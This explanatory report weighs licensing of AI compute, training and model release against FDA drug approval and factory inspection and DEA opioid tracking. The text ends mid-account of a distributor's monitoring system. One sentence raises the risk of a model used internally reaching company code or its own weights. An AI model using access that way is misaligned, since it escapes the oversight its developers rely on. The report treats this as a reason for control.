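# Drug and Nuclear Licensing as Models for Governing AI Compute

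## What does a license do, and which parts of AI development could be licensed?

A license is official permission for an activity that is illegal without it. Governments license hairdressers as well as reactor operators, but the strictest regimes cover goods that can do great harm in the wrong hands. A company needs an agency's approval to sell a new medicine, stock morphine or hold enriched uranium, and the agency can attach conditions to that approval and later withdraw it. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed similar treatment for frontier models, the AI systems at or near the highest general capability of their time. That year, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included a licensing regime, as Smith recounts in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024).

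Many of the proposals attach the license to compute, meaning the processing power that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. The United States already requires licenses for some exports of AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100.

### A ban with exceptions

Under a licensing regime, an activity is illegal until an agency approves it. The applicant generally has to prove that it qualifies, according to USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies*. In most trades, by contrast, a firm may sell what it likes until somebody shows a reason to stop it.

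Governments also have milder tools than licensing. Registration puts a firm on a list, and any firm that fills in the form correctly is added. A reporting duty requires a firm to tell the state what it is doing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs (the computations that produce AI models) above 10²⁶ operations to the government and hand over the results of safety tests. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the order's main legal basis appears to have been a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the president collect information. A company that had filed its reports could continue training, whatever the reports contained. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

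A product standard sets requirements that a product must meet, but the maker does not need approval before selling it. Liability rules do not require prior approval either; they make a firm pay for harm after it has caused it.

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute on how US federal agencies act, defines "license" broadly enough to include registrations, memberships and statutory exemptions, so the legal term doesn't help much in telling these apart. When comparing regimes, it is more useful to ask whether the agency can refuse permission.

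Smith argues for a power to refuse licenses because some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that a rule that applies only after the event comes too late. That argument is strong for harms that no company could pay for but much weaker for ordinary ones, since licensing also delays people who would have done no damage. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, are broadly sympathetic to controls on compute but would reserve them for risks that justify control in advance. Smith himself warns that overbroad rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies.

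### The working parts

A licensing regime must specify which activity requires a license and, usually, above what quantity. When that quantity is an amount of compute, it is usually called a compute threshold. For example, a US export rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a license to send advanced chips to foreign data centers that will supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A threshold exempts small users, but others can try to avoid the license requirement by staying below it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule therefore adds together the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work, so that an operator cannot avoid the requirement by spreading chips over several buildings.

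A license also sets conditions on the applicant. For AI developers, Smith suggests secure facilities, programs against insider threats, periodic tests of the model during training, and monitoring after release. He concedes that the science of testing models is at an early stage, which matters because an agency can enforce a condition only if it can tell whether the applicant has met it.

Inspectors check the conditions on site and use records to reconstruct what happened between visits. Under the November rule, an exporter should keep records of the foreign data center's know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier finds out who its customer is, who controls that customer, and what the customer will do with the goods or service. If the data center will not supply the information, the exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping.

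Most licenses expire or need amendment when circumstances change, and renewal lets the agency review the holder again. Under the export rule, an operator must obtain authorization before switching chips that have already arrived to the restricted use. Suspension and revocation are the agency's strongest powers over a license holder because they can close a business, whereas a fine only costs it money. They have no effect on someone who never applied. For unlicensed activity, the state needs ordinary fines and prison terms, as well as a way to find offenders, since it has no license records for them.

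Licenses also differ in what they apply to. A driver's license applies to a person, and a restaurant's liquor license to a person or a site. Type approval in the European Union applies to a product, so once an authority has approved a car model, the maker can sell any number of identical cars. A prescription permits a single transaction and names one drug, one quantity and one patient, though a doctor issues it rather than an agency. A pharmacy sale of morphine involves all of these, since a licensed pharmacist dispenses an approved drug against a prescription.

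Chip export licenses have mostly worked like prescriptions. Under the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, an applicant had to attach a purchase order, and the agency would generally license no more than the quantity ordered.

### From chip design to released model

A designer such as Nvidia draws up the circuit for an AI chip but owns no factory. A fab, or chip factory, makes the chip on a silicon wafer. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. A packaging firm, or the fab itself, then joins the bare chip to its memory and encloses both. A server maker mounts the packaged chips in machines, often eight to a machine, and a data center operator installs the machines by the thousand and links them with fast networking. Sastry and colleagues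 calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking.

A few developers own their data centers, but most rent from a cloud company, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google outside China. Developers who rent still carry out the training run themselves. The model starts with random numbers, called weights, which the run adjusts as it processes huge amounts of data. Further training with less compute then makes the model more useful. The developer can keep the finished file of weights and sell access to the model through a website or programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and modify.

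A license could apply at four stages of AI development: making chips, holding many of them, training a model, and releasing it. Smith counts three stages (hardware, training and deployment), and the Institute for Law & AI uses a similar division. It makes sense to split the hardware stage, though, because the firms that make chips are mostly not the ones that accumulate them, and an inspector would check different things at each.

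Smith uses the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would hold a license for its high-performance data centers, and OpenAI would need a second license to train a frontier model in one of them and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Alternatively, a single license issued before development begins could set conditions for every later stage, or the state could license only the release and refuse permission if the developer had trained the model carelessly.

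Licensing only the release of models is the lightest design, but it would miss a thief who copies the weights out of a badly secured cluster and never applies for a license. Sastry and colleagues add that a model can do damage while its developer uses it only internally, where it may have easier access to the company's private code and even to its own weights. Both risks are reasons for some control over training itself. US law currently provides little basis for such control, and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that a full regime for tracking and licensing hardware, training and dissemination would almost certainly need new legislation.

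The United States briefly had something close to a license for releasing models. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration created a license requirement for exporting the weights of unpublished models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie described in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

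### How to measure compute

Thresholds commonly use one of two units. One measures the total computation in a training run, and the other measures a chip's computing power.

Computing work is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second at 16-bit precision, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could perform 2 × 10¹⁹ a second and would reach the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

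In practice the run would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum performance that a run achieves. At 40 percent utilization, the 58 days would become 145. A regulator who knows only how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, can therefore calculate the run's maximum size but not its actual size.

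US export rules rate the chip instead, by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) comes down to this:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which was the threshold for the most tightly controlled class of data-center chips in that text. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score. The formula includes bit length because shorter numbers are easier to multiply, so the rating would otherwise depend on the designer's choice of format. If a chip handles several formats, the highest score counts.

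The November 2026 rule applies above a total of 12,000,000 TPP. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch figure of about 750 H100s for this threshold, which works out to around 16,000 TPP per chip. At 40 percent utilization, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A limit on holding chips can therefore apply at a far smaller scale than a limit on training, and comparing how strict two proposals are requires converting their units first.

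### Why compute, rather than data or people

In 2018, Tim Hwang drew attention to compute as a means of governing AI. Sastry and colleagues later made the full case, and much of the debate since then starts from their paper. Five of its nineteen authors listed OpenAI, a likely license holder, as an affiliation. The authors disagreed about which controls would be desirable, and their argument is mainly about what is feasible. AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. They argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few firms produce it. They also compare it with uranium.

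Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings, a lot of electricity, and permits for both. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But an operator could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centers run ordinary computing but look the same as AI data centers in satellite photographs.

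Excludability means the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that one customer is using is also unavailable to others. Published data and algorithms have neither property, since copies cost almost nothing. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

An inspector can measure compute by counting chips and reading their specifications, but nobody has a comparable measure for a research team's talent.

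The chip industry is highly concentrated. In 2020, TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometer generation and below, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors when the paper came out. Concentration looks like the least secure of the four properties, because market shares can change, while the other three properties follow largely from the fact that chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues report worries that export controls were pushing China to build an independent supply chain.

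All four properties describe hardware, and they weaken at later stages of AI development. The paper rates a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. A license for making or holding chips can rely on physical inspection, but a training license depends on the developer or the cloud company disclosing what the chips are doing, because a data center looks the same from outside whatever the workload. The state can observe even less at release, because a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips to run, and once the weights are public there is no practical way to find every copy.

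## How are medicines approved and their factories inspected?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug, and it inspects the factories that make the drug, including those abroad. Drug approval resembles a license to release an AI model, while factory inspection is closer to what a license for chip fabs or data centers would involve.

### How the FDA got its powers

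Congress expanded drug regulation mostly after scandals and deaths. In 1906, after reports of filthy meatpacking plants and fraudulent patent medicines, it banned adulterated and mislabeled food and drugs. Companies could still sell a new drug without getting approval first.

In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol to make a syrup. The solvent is poisonous, and more than 100 people died, including dozens of children. No law required Massengill to test the syrup for safety. Officials could seize it only because the company had labeled it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time.

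Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the company for better safety data. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The same law tightened control of human trials and required drug factories to follow Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), a set of rules on equipment, procedures and records.

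### One drug, from first trial to pharmacy

Suppose a company has a new cancer drug that shrinks tumors in mice. Federal law forbids shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, even to a hospital for a trial, so the company applies for an exemption. The application contains the animal results, a description of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin. The agency objects by imposing a "clinical hold", which it can also impose later if patients are unexpectedly harmed. An ethics committee separate from the FDA must also approve the trial.

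In phase 1, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 usually involves up to a few hundred patients and tests for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 may include several thousand, typically assigned at random to the new drug or the existing treatment. The company doesn't need a new license for each phase but must submit the plan for each trial. The FDA can delay or stop a phase 2 or phase 3 trial on safety grounds or because the design is clearly too weak to answer the trial's question.

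The company then applies to sell the drug for a stated use. The FDA can turn away an incomplete application without reviewing it. If it reviews the application, it weighs the drug's benefits against its risks and can decline approval in a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies. Mondaq's *Root Causes* points out that problems at the factory alone can lead to such a letter.

The FDA may inspect the factory before it approves a drug. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes these pre-approval inspections in *Drug Safety* (2024). Inspectors verify that the data in the application are authentic and that the plant can make the drug to the required standard. The FDA can skip the inspection if the plant has already passed one for a similar or more complex product and there are no new concerns.

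Even a large trial can miss rare harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 patients. Companies must therefore keep reporting side effects after approval, and the FDA can require further studies or a new warning on the label. The FDA can also withdraw the approval, but it generally has to offer the company a hearing first, which makes removing a drug harder than refusing one.

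Once the patents expire, other companies can apply to sell generic copies. They do not have to repeat the trials, but they must show that their version has the same active ingredient and, usually, that the body absorbs it the same way. Generics account for about 90 percent of US prescriptions. Because the copies are interchangeable, their makers compete mostly on price.

### Inside the factory

Any plant that makes drugs for the American market must register with the FDA every year and list its products. The FDA uses registration to find the plants it inspects, but registration is not a license. In September 2023, 58 percent of the registered plants were overseas.

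Section 704 of the 1938 act, as later amended, lets inspectors enter a drug factory at reasonable times after they show their credentials and a written notice. They do not need to suspect a violation, and refusing them is a crime. In a plant that makes prescription drugs, they can examine records, processes and controls, though not financial data or most sales data. They have no power to force entry to a foreign plant, but since 2012 US law has treated a drug as adulterated if its maker delays or refuses an inspection, and the FDA can turn adulterated drugs away at the border.

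The GMP rules, in parts 210 and 211 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, deal more with how a plant operates than with the drugs it makes. One reason is that a sterility test uses up the sample, so no company can test every vial it sells. Instead, the plant must have written procedures, validated test methods, complete laboratory records and a quality unit with the authority to reject a batch. For each batch, it records the ingredients and their weights, the equipment, the test results, and who performed and checked each significant step. Investigators can use this record to reconstruct what happened if something goes wrong later. A drug from a plant that breaks these rules is legally adulterated, even if the drug itself has no defect.

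The FDA does little laboratory testing of its own. According to the news organization ProPublica, the agency tested 46 drugs in fiscal year 2025, and for 29 of them it tested only one manufacturer's version. All but one passed every test. In late 2026 the agency announced that it would test more drugs but didn't say how many.

When inspectors find problems, they give the company a list on Form 483. The list is not the FDA's final judgment, and the company can reply. The agency then classifies the inspection as "no action indicated", "voluntary action indicated" if it is content to leave corrections to the company, or "official action indicated" if the violations are serious enough for enforcement. In fiscal year 2019, 13 percent of inspections ended in "official action indicated".

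Enforcement often begins with a warning letter, which gives the company 15 working days to respond. The FDA can withhold approval of new drugs made at the plant until the company fixes the violations. It can also put a foreign plant on an import alert, under which border staff detain the plant's drugs and refuse them entry, as Pharma Manufacturing's *Intas hit with FDA warning letter* explains. The agency generally needs a court order to stop an American plant that will not cooperate, so it can block a foreign plant's drugs more quickly.

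### How often inspectors come

GAO's figures include inspections before approval, routine surveillance, and visits in response to a specific complaint or problem:

| Location of plant | Inspections, fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2023 | Plants subject to inspection, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 305 | 9 | 212 | 592 |
| China | 167 | 25 | 90 | 487 |
| All foreign countries | 977 | 59 | 621 | 2,763 |
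| United States | 694 | 306 | 444 | 1,980 |
| Total | 1,671 | 365 | 1,065 | 4,743 |

At the 2023 rate, the FDA would inspect the average plant every four and a half years, and the average Chinese plant every five and a half. However, the FDA ranks plants by risk and inspects some much more often than others. It can also rely on European regulators' reports instead of sending its own staff, which helps explain why it made only 20 inspections in Germany, where 195 plants supply the American market.

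The pandemic stopped almost all foreign inspections for most of 2020, but GAO (2022) found that their number had already been falling since 2016. The pause created a backlog of plants that the FDA had never inspected or had not visited in five years. Inspectors working through the backlog had less time for the plants the agency considered most dangerous. In fiscal year 2024 the FDA planned shorter visits to some low-risk plants to free up time, and GAO reported that the share of planned surveillance inspections at higher-risk plants had begun to rise again.

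Staffing has been a longer-lasting problem. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators for its main pool of about 230 positions and lost as many. They left for reasons including travel, pay and workload. In June 2024, seven of the nine investigator positions in the China office were vacant. About a third of the main pool lacked the experience to inspect a foreign plant alone, according to MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025). Two inspectors quoted in the article thought the agency needed another 100 to 200 experienced people.

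Foreign plants also used to get far more warning than American ones, up to 12 weeks according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). No law required this. The FDA began a trial of unannounced visits in India and China in 2022, and in May 2025 it announced that it would expand them. News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers* puts the unannounced share of inspections in India at 87 percent in the latest fiscal year, up from 47 percent a year earlier. (The article has that year ending on March 31, while the FDA's fiscal year ends on September 30, so the exact period is unclear.)

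Unannounced visits need more staff. For safety, the FDA sent two investigators on each one in the trial, whereas most inspectors on earlier foreign visits had traveled alone. When one team arrived, the company had gone out of business.

Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) counts 212 inspections of Indian drug plants with known outcomes in 2025, down from 284 in 2024. "Official action indicated" outcomes fell from 20 to 11. Their share of inspections fell less sharply, from about 7 percent to 5 percent, and with so few cases the drop may be partly chance.

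### The Intas plant

Intas Pharmaceuticals made generic cancer drugs at a plant near Ahmedabad, India, and sold them in the United States through its subsidiary, Accord. Three FDA investigators inspected the plant from November 22 to December 2, 2022. About 150 meters from the plant, they found a truck full of plastic bags containing shredded and hand-torn documents, according to the FDA's list of findings (2022). Employees told them that the material was from that day and the day before. With the employees' help, the investigators pieced some scraps together and identified original test records for drugs sold in the US. They described a "cascade of failure" in the quality unit's oversight.

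The laboratory's surviving records were unreliable too. Analysts had reported fewer microbial colonies than investigators could see on the same plates. They had also adjusted chemical test readings by hand, so that some results passed when they should have prompted an investigation. Reviewers looked only at the adjusted readings. One analyst had poured acetic acid into a trash bin containing weighing records, according to the FDA's warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023). FDA inspectors had found similar problems at the plant in May 2019, and Intas had proposed specific fixes.

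Because the test records were incomplete, neither Intas nor the FDA could rely on them to show that the drugs were sound. The findings did not, however, prove that the drugs were contaminated or too weak.

Intas shut the plant voluntarily after the inspection. It had supplied about half of the cisplatin in the US, according to a pharmacist cited in Firstpost's *Why is the US facing a shortage of cancer drugs?*. Doctors use cisplatin and its close relative carboplatin, both cheap drugs, against many common cancers, including lung and ovarian cancer. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists reported a shortage of cisplatin in January 2023 and of carboplatin in late March. Buyers who could no longer get Intas's products turned to the few remaining makers, as CIDRAP's *Life-threatening cancer drug shortages are result of a cascade of troubles* describes, and those makers ran short too.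 Hospitals began planning how to ration treatment.

Other companies could not quickly fill the gap. KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics* reports that Pfizer and Fresenius Kabi increased carboplatin production, but not enough to end the shortage. Both drugs need dedicated sterile production lines, and companies need FDA approval to expand or change one. Low prices had also made generics unattractive, and an industry representative estimated that companies lost money on about half of them. In 2020, Congress had given the FDA the power to require contingency plans for shortages, but the agency had not yet issued the guidance to enforce it. A hospital purchasing executive quoted in MDedge's reprint of the KFF article said that no cisplatin maker had a plan ready.

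The FDA put the plant on an import alert on June 1, 2023, six months after the inspection. In a letter to Intas on June 2, it exempted 25 medically necessary drugs from the ban, including cisplatin and carboplatin. An outside expert had to review the records of each exempted batch and certify it, but this could happen up to 45 days after Intas had released the batch. For batches already in storage, an independent laboratory had to repeat the tests three times. The same day, the FDA's commissioner announced emergency permission to import cisplatin from China.

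The shortage resulted from Intas's own decision to stop making cisplatin. The FDA never banned the company's version, and it spent the following months trying to get more of the drug into the country. In mid-June, Accord still had no date for restarting production.

ProPublica found that since 2013 the FDA had let more than 20 banned foreign factories keep sending certain drugs to the United States, over 150 products in all. It also found more than 600 complaints in the agency's files about exempted drugs from three of those factories, two of them run by Intas, as MPR News (2025) reported. Such complaints don't prove that a drug caused the reported harm. Senators Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand objected that the exemptions endangered patients. Intas replied that it had shipped exempted drugs under outside supervision with safety testing, and that some were never sent to the United States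 because the FDA found other suppliers.

The senators have a point, but a strict ban would have endangered patients too. Untreated cancer is a more certain danger than a drug with doubtful records, and the FDA had to choose between them because there were so few other suppliers. The agency still had some leverage, since the ban covered everything else the plant made for the US and the FDA could withhold approval of new products. Even so, record-keeping problems at the company continued. In September 2025, inspectors at another Intas plant found that a quality-assurance employee had asked a software vendor to alter electronic batch records. At least one change left no trace in the audit trail, according to the FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2026). Intas maintained that the changes only corrected inaccuracies.

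A regulator can hardly close a plant that few others can replace, even if it has the legal power to do so. TSMC's share of advanced chipmaking is larger than Intas's share of cisplatin was, and a new fab takes years to build. An agency that found serious violations at a TSMC fab would probably have to leave it running under supervision, as the FDA tried to do with Intas's cisplatin. To make revocation a credible threat, the agency would need to arrange stockpiles or spare capacity elsewhere before it found such violations.

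## How are controlled drugs tracked, and why did the records not stop diversion?

FDA approval and factory inspection protect patients from drugs that don't work or are badly made. They protect people much less from addictive drugs, because even a well-made tablet of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, can kill someone who takes it without medical supervision. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 therefore adds a second set of controls for these drugs. It aims to prevent diversion, the movement of a controlled good from a permitted holder or use to one that isn't permitted. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, enforces the Act.

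Proposals for a chip registry, which would record each AI chip's serial number, owner and location, rely on much the same kind of reporting as the tracking of controlled drugs. The DEA has collected reports on these drugs since the 1970s. The reports documented the opioid epidemic in great detail as it happened, but the agency did little with them for years.

### A closed system

The act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II covers medicines with a high risk of abuse, including oxycodone and morphine. The rules loosen from there down to Schedule V, which includes some codeine cough syrups.

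Apart from a few exempt groups, everyone who makes, imports, distributes, prescribes or dispenses these drugs must register with the DEA. There were about 1.7 million registrants at the time of the Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Registrants may supply only each other or a patient with a valid prescription, so officials call the system "closed". This registration is a license, because the DEA can refuse, suspend or revoke it.

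For Schedules I and II, the DEA also limits production. Each year it sets an aggregate production quota, the maximum amount of a substance that all American manufacturers together may make. It gives each bulk manufacturer a share of that amount, and it gives companies that turn the bulk drug into tablets a separate quota for what they may buy. (The United States has no such ceiling for AI chips.)

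Registrants must count their stock when they start business and at least every two years after that. They must also keep records of what they receive and supply, and report any theft or loss to the DEA within one business day of discovering it. Manufacturers and distributors report their transactions in the most strictly controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System. "Reverse distributors", which take back unwanted stock, also report to ARCOS, according to NCPA's *Register for DEA’s free ARCOS virtual seminar* (2025). Distributors must also tell the DEA about suspicious orders, including those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

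### One batch of oxycodone

Suppose a bulk manufacturer makes 100 kilograms of oxycodone, which counts against its manufacturing quota. A tablet maker buys the whole batch, using up part of its own quota, and presses it into about 3.7 million tablets of 30 milligrams. The tablet maker has to account in its records for the powder that came in, the tablets that went out and any waste.

A distributor then orders 500,000 of the tablets. For a Schedule II drug, it must use a paper or electronic DEA order form that identifies the buyer, the drug and the quantity. The tablet maker reports the sale to ARCOS and the distributor reports the purchase, so the DEA can compare the two reports. When the distributor ships 10,000 tablets to a pharmacy, it reports that sale too.

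ARCOS tracks drugs as far as the pharmacy but contains nothing on sales to patients (DEA, 2019). The pharmacy keeps the prescriptions on file, and a state database called a prescription drug monitoring program records who prescribed the drugs and who received them. In 2019, some states let DEA investigators see this data if they had an open investigation, while others required a subpoena or a search warrant. Vermont did not let law enforcement see it at all.

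These records are good at revealing theft. If a warehouse worker steals 2,000 tablets, the next count should come up short. But suppose a pharmacy's customers bought their prescriptions for cash from a doctor at a "pill mill", a clinic that hands out painkillers without a medical reason. The manufacturer, distributor and pharmacy have all sold to someone who appeared entitled to buy, and every count matches. The only warning in the ARCOS data is the large number of tablets the pharmacy buys.

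### Serial numbers against counterfeits

ARCOS records quantities of a product but cannot identify a particular bottle. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 makes it possible to identify individual bottles of most prescription drugs. Its main purpose is to keep counterfeit, stolen and contaminated medicines out of the supply chain. The year before it passed, fake vials of the cancer drug Avastin with no active ingredient reached American clinics.

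Each package now carries a barcode with a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date. Whoever sells the package must send the buyer matching electronic data, and a pharmacist who doubts a bottle can ask the manufacturer whether the serial number is real. Companies hold the data themselves, rather than in a central government database, and must produce it when officials investigate a suspect product.

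The law originally required electronic tracing of individual packages by November 27, 2023, but much of the industry wasn't ready. In 2024, the FDA granted exemptions that moved the deadline to May 27, 2025, for manufacturers, August 27, 2025, for wholesale distributors and November 27, 2025, for larger pharmacies. Pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians have until November 27, 2026.

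Serial numbers would probably not have prevented much opioid diversion, because the tablets were genuine and the companies selling them were licensed. But the numbers would have helped police trace a seized bottle back to the pharmacy that bought it.

### Quotas between countries

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs extends the closed system to international trade. Its members must license private companies that make or trade narcotics. Each year, every government sends the International Narcotics Control Board, a body of 13 experts in Vienna, an estimate of how much of each drug the country will need. The estimates limit supply, because a country may not make and import more than it needs for medicine, science, exports and its planned stocks. If a government sends no estimate, the board makes one for it.

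An international shipment needs a permit from the importing government and then another from the exporting government. Both governments report their trade to the board, which compares the figures. If one country reports exporting 50 kilograms of morphine and the other reports receiving 40, the board asks them to explain the difference. It can also tell exporting countries to stop shipping to a country that has exceeded its estimate.

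For many years, the board has reported very little diversion from legal trade between countries. But it has no inspectors of its own, and it depends largely on governments to judge how much medicine their people need. In the United States, the DEA office that sets domestic quotas also prepares the estimates for the UN system, so the treaty provided little independent check on those quotas when opioid use began to rise.

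### What ARCOS recorded

Companies shipped 8.4 billion pills of the opioids oxycodone and hydrocodone to commercial pharmacies in 2006 and 12.6 billion in 2012, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Prescription opioids contributed to more than 100,000 deaths over those seven years. *Overdoses soared even as prescription pain pills plunged* (Rich and Ovalle, 2023) reports that shipments peaked at 12.8 billion pills in 2011 and fell by nearly 45 percent by 2019. The database recorded more than 145 billion of these pills from 2006 to 2019.

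You can't tell from national totals how many pills were diverted, because many went to patients in real pain. The local figures are much harder to explain that way. Mingo County, West Virginia, received 29 million pills between 2006 and 2009, or 274 a year for every resident, compared with about 28 nationally in 2006. The Sun Journal reported that one family-run pharmacy in Clinton County, Kentucky, bought nearly 6.8 million pills in seven years, or 96 a year for each of the county's roughly 10,000 people. Figures like these are a strong reason to inspect a pharmacy, though they don't prove that it broke the law.

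The DEA had this data all along, but the public first saw it in 2019, after newspapers fought in court for a year to obtain it. KFF Health News' *America Was Saturated With 76 Billion Pain Pills For Half A Decade* reports that six companies distributed 75 percent of the pills between 2006 and 2012. The DEA supervised this concentrated market poorly, although Sastry and colleagues count market concentration among the reasons compute should be easy to govern.

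### Data that nobody analyzed in time

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the DEA had responded slowly to the rise in opioid abuse and had not used its data effectively. Some companies reported to ARCOS monthly and others quarterly, so the agency often waited a full year for complete data. As a result, staff could not list suspicious buyers for 2017 until 2018. ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, as well as the sedatives that many people take with opioids.

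These gaps explain only a small part of the failure. ARCOS covered oxycodone and hydrocodone, and a one-year delay mattered less because the surge lasted more than a decade. Even with old data, an analyst who divided each county's pill count by its population would have found Mingo County.

The suspicious-order reports were in a worse state. The DEA had set up a central database for them in 2008, but the regulation required companies to send their reports to local field offices, and nobody arranged for those offices to pass them on. Only eight of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had reports in the database, and all eight had signed special agreements with the DEA after earlier violations. When the auditors asked field offices for the remaining reports, staff could not find them. One DEA manager called the database a "joke" and said field staff had no access to it until 2017.

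Each distributor could see only its own sales, so a pharmacy could buy an ordinary amount from each of several suppliers without any of them noticing how large the total was. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *The least you need to know about ARCOS*, the DEA added a tool to ARCOS in February 2018 that shows a distributor how many competitors have sold a drug to the same buyer in the last six months. Later that year, Congress required the DEA to share anonymized ARCOS data with manufacturers and distributors, and to set up a central database for suspicious orders that every company would use.

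### Quotas that followed sales

The DEA raised the amount of oxycodone that American manufacturers could make from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 kilograms in 2013, an increase of 346 percent. The 2013 quota was enough for about 5.7 billion 30-milligram tablets. The agency made only small cuts over the next three years, then reduced the quota to 101,500 kilograms in 2017 and 95,692 in 2018.

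When the DEA set quotas, it considered the FDA's estimate of medical need, recent sales and trends in demand. Sales included tablets that pill mill customers bought at pharmacies, so diversion in one year helped to justify a higher quota in the next. The regulations allowed the agency to consider "any relevant factor", but they did not list diversion as one until 2018.

It is unclear how much lower the quota should have been. In 2002 the DEA gave Purdue Pharma, which made the oxycodone brand OxyContin, a smaller quota than it wanted, and officials later described how hard it was to limit abuse without leaving patients short. A quota limits the total supply but doesn't direct tablets to the people who need them. If the DEA had cut production sharply while pill mills were still buying, some ordinary patients would have had trouble getting the drug.

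The timing also suggests that the quota was not the main limit on sales. Pill shipments peaked in 2011, two years before the oxycodone quota did, and had been falling for about five years when the DEA made its first large cut. High quotas made the surge possible, but police raids on pill mills, enforcement against distributors and more cautious prescribing probably did more than the quota cuts to reduce shipments. By then many users were already addicted. Overdose deaths kept rising as people switched to heroin and then to illegally made fentanyl, neither of which came through the DEA's closed system.

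Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) reports that companies facing lawsuits over the opioid epidemic have argued that they made no more than the DEA allowed. This is a fair criticism of the DEA, but it is a weak defense for the companies because a production quota does not approve any particular sale, and distributors had a separate duty to report suspicious customers.

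### Licensed firms as the channel

Most of the DEA's registrants are doctors and pharmacies, which the agency rarely investigated before registering. Only two of its field divisions routinely checked pharmacy applicants. The others registered any pharmacy that had a valid state license. The application form included questions about past misconduct, but several investigators told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that if a state-licensed applicant reported none, the DEA approved the application without checking with the state boards.

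With so little screening at the start, the system depended heavily on distributors to notice dishonest pharmacies. Masters Pharmaceutical, a distributor, shows how that could fail. In 2008 the DEA accused it of failing to report suspicious hydrocodone orders that it filled for rogue internet pharmacies. Masters paid $500,000 to settle the case in 2009 and promised to build a monitoring system.

The new system was sensible as written. For each drug, a computer program set each pharmacy's limit at the most doses it had ordered in any of the past six months. If a pharmacy went over the limit, ordered more often than before or departed from its usual pattern, the program held the order. An employee then had to ask the pharmacy for an explanation, check it independently and obtain a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month. If doubts remained, Masters was supposed to report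 the order and refuse to fill it.

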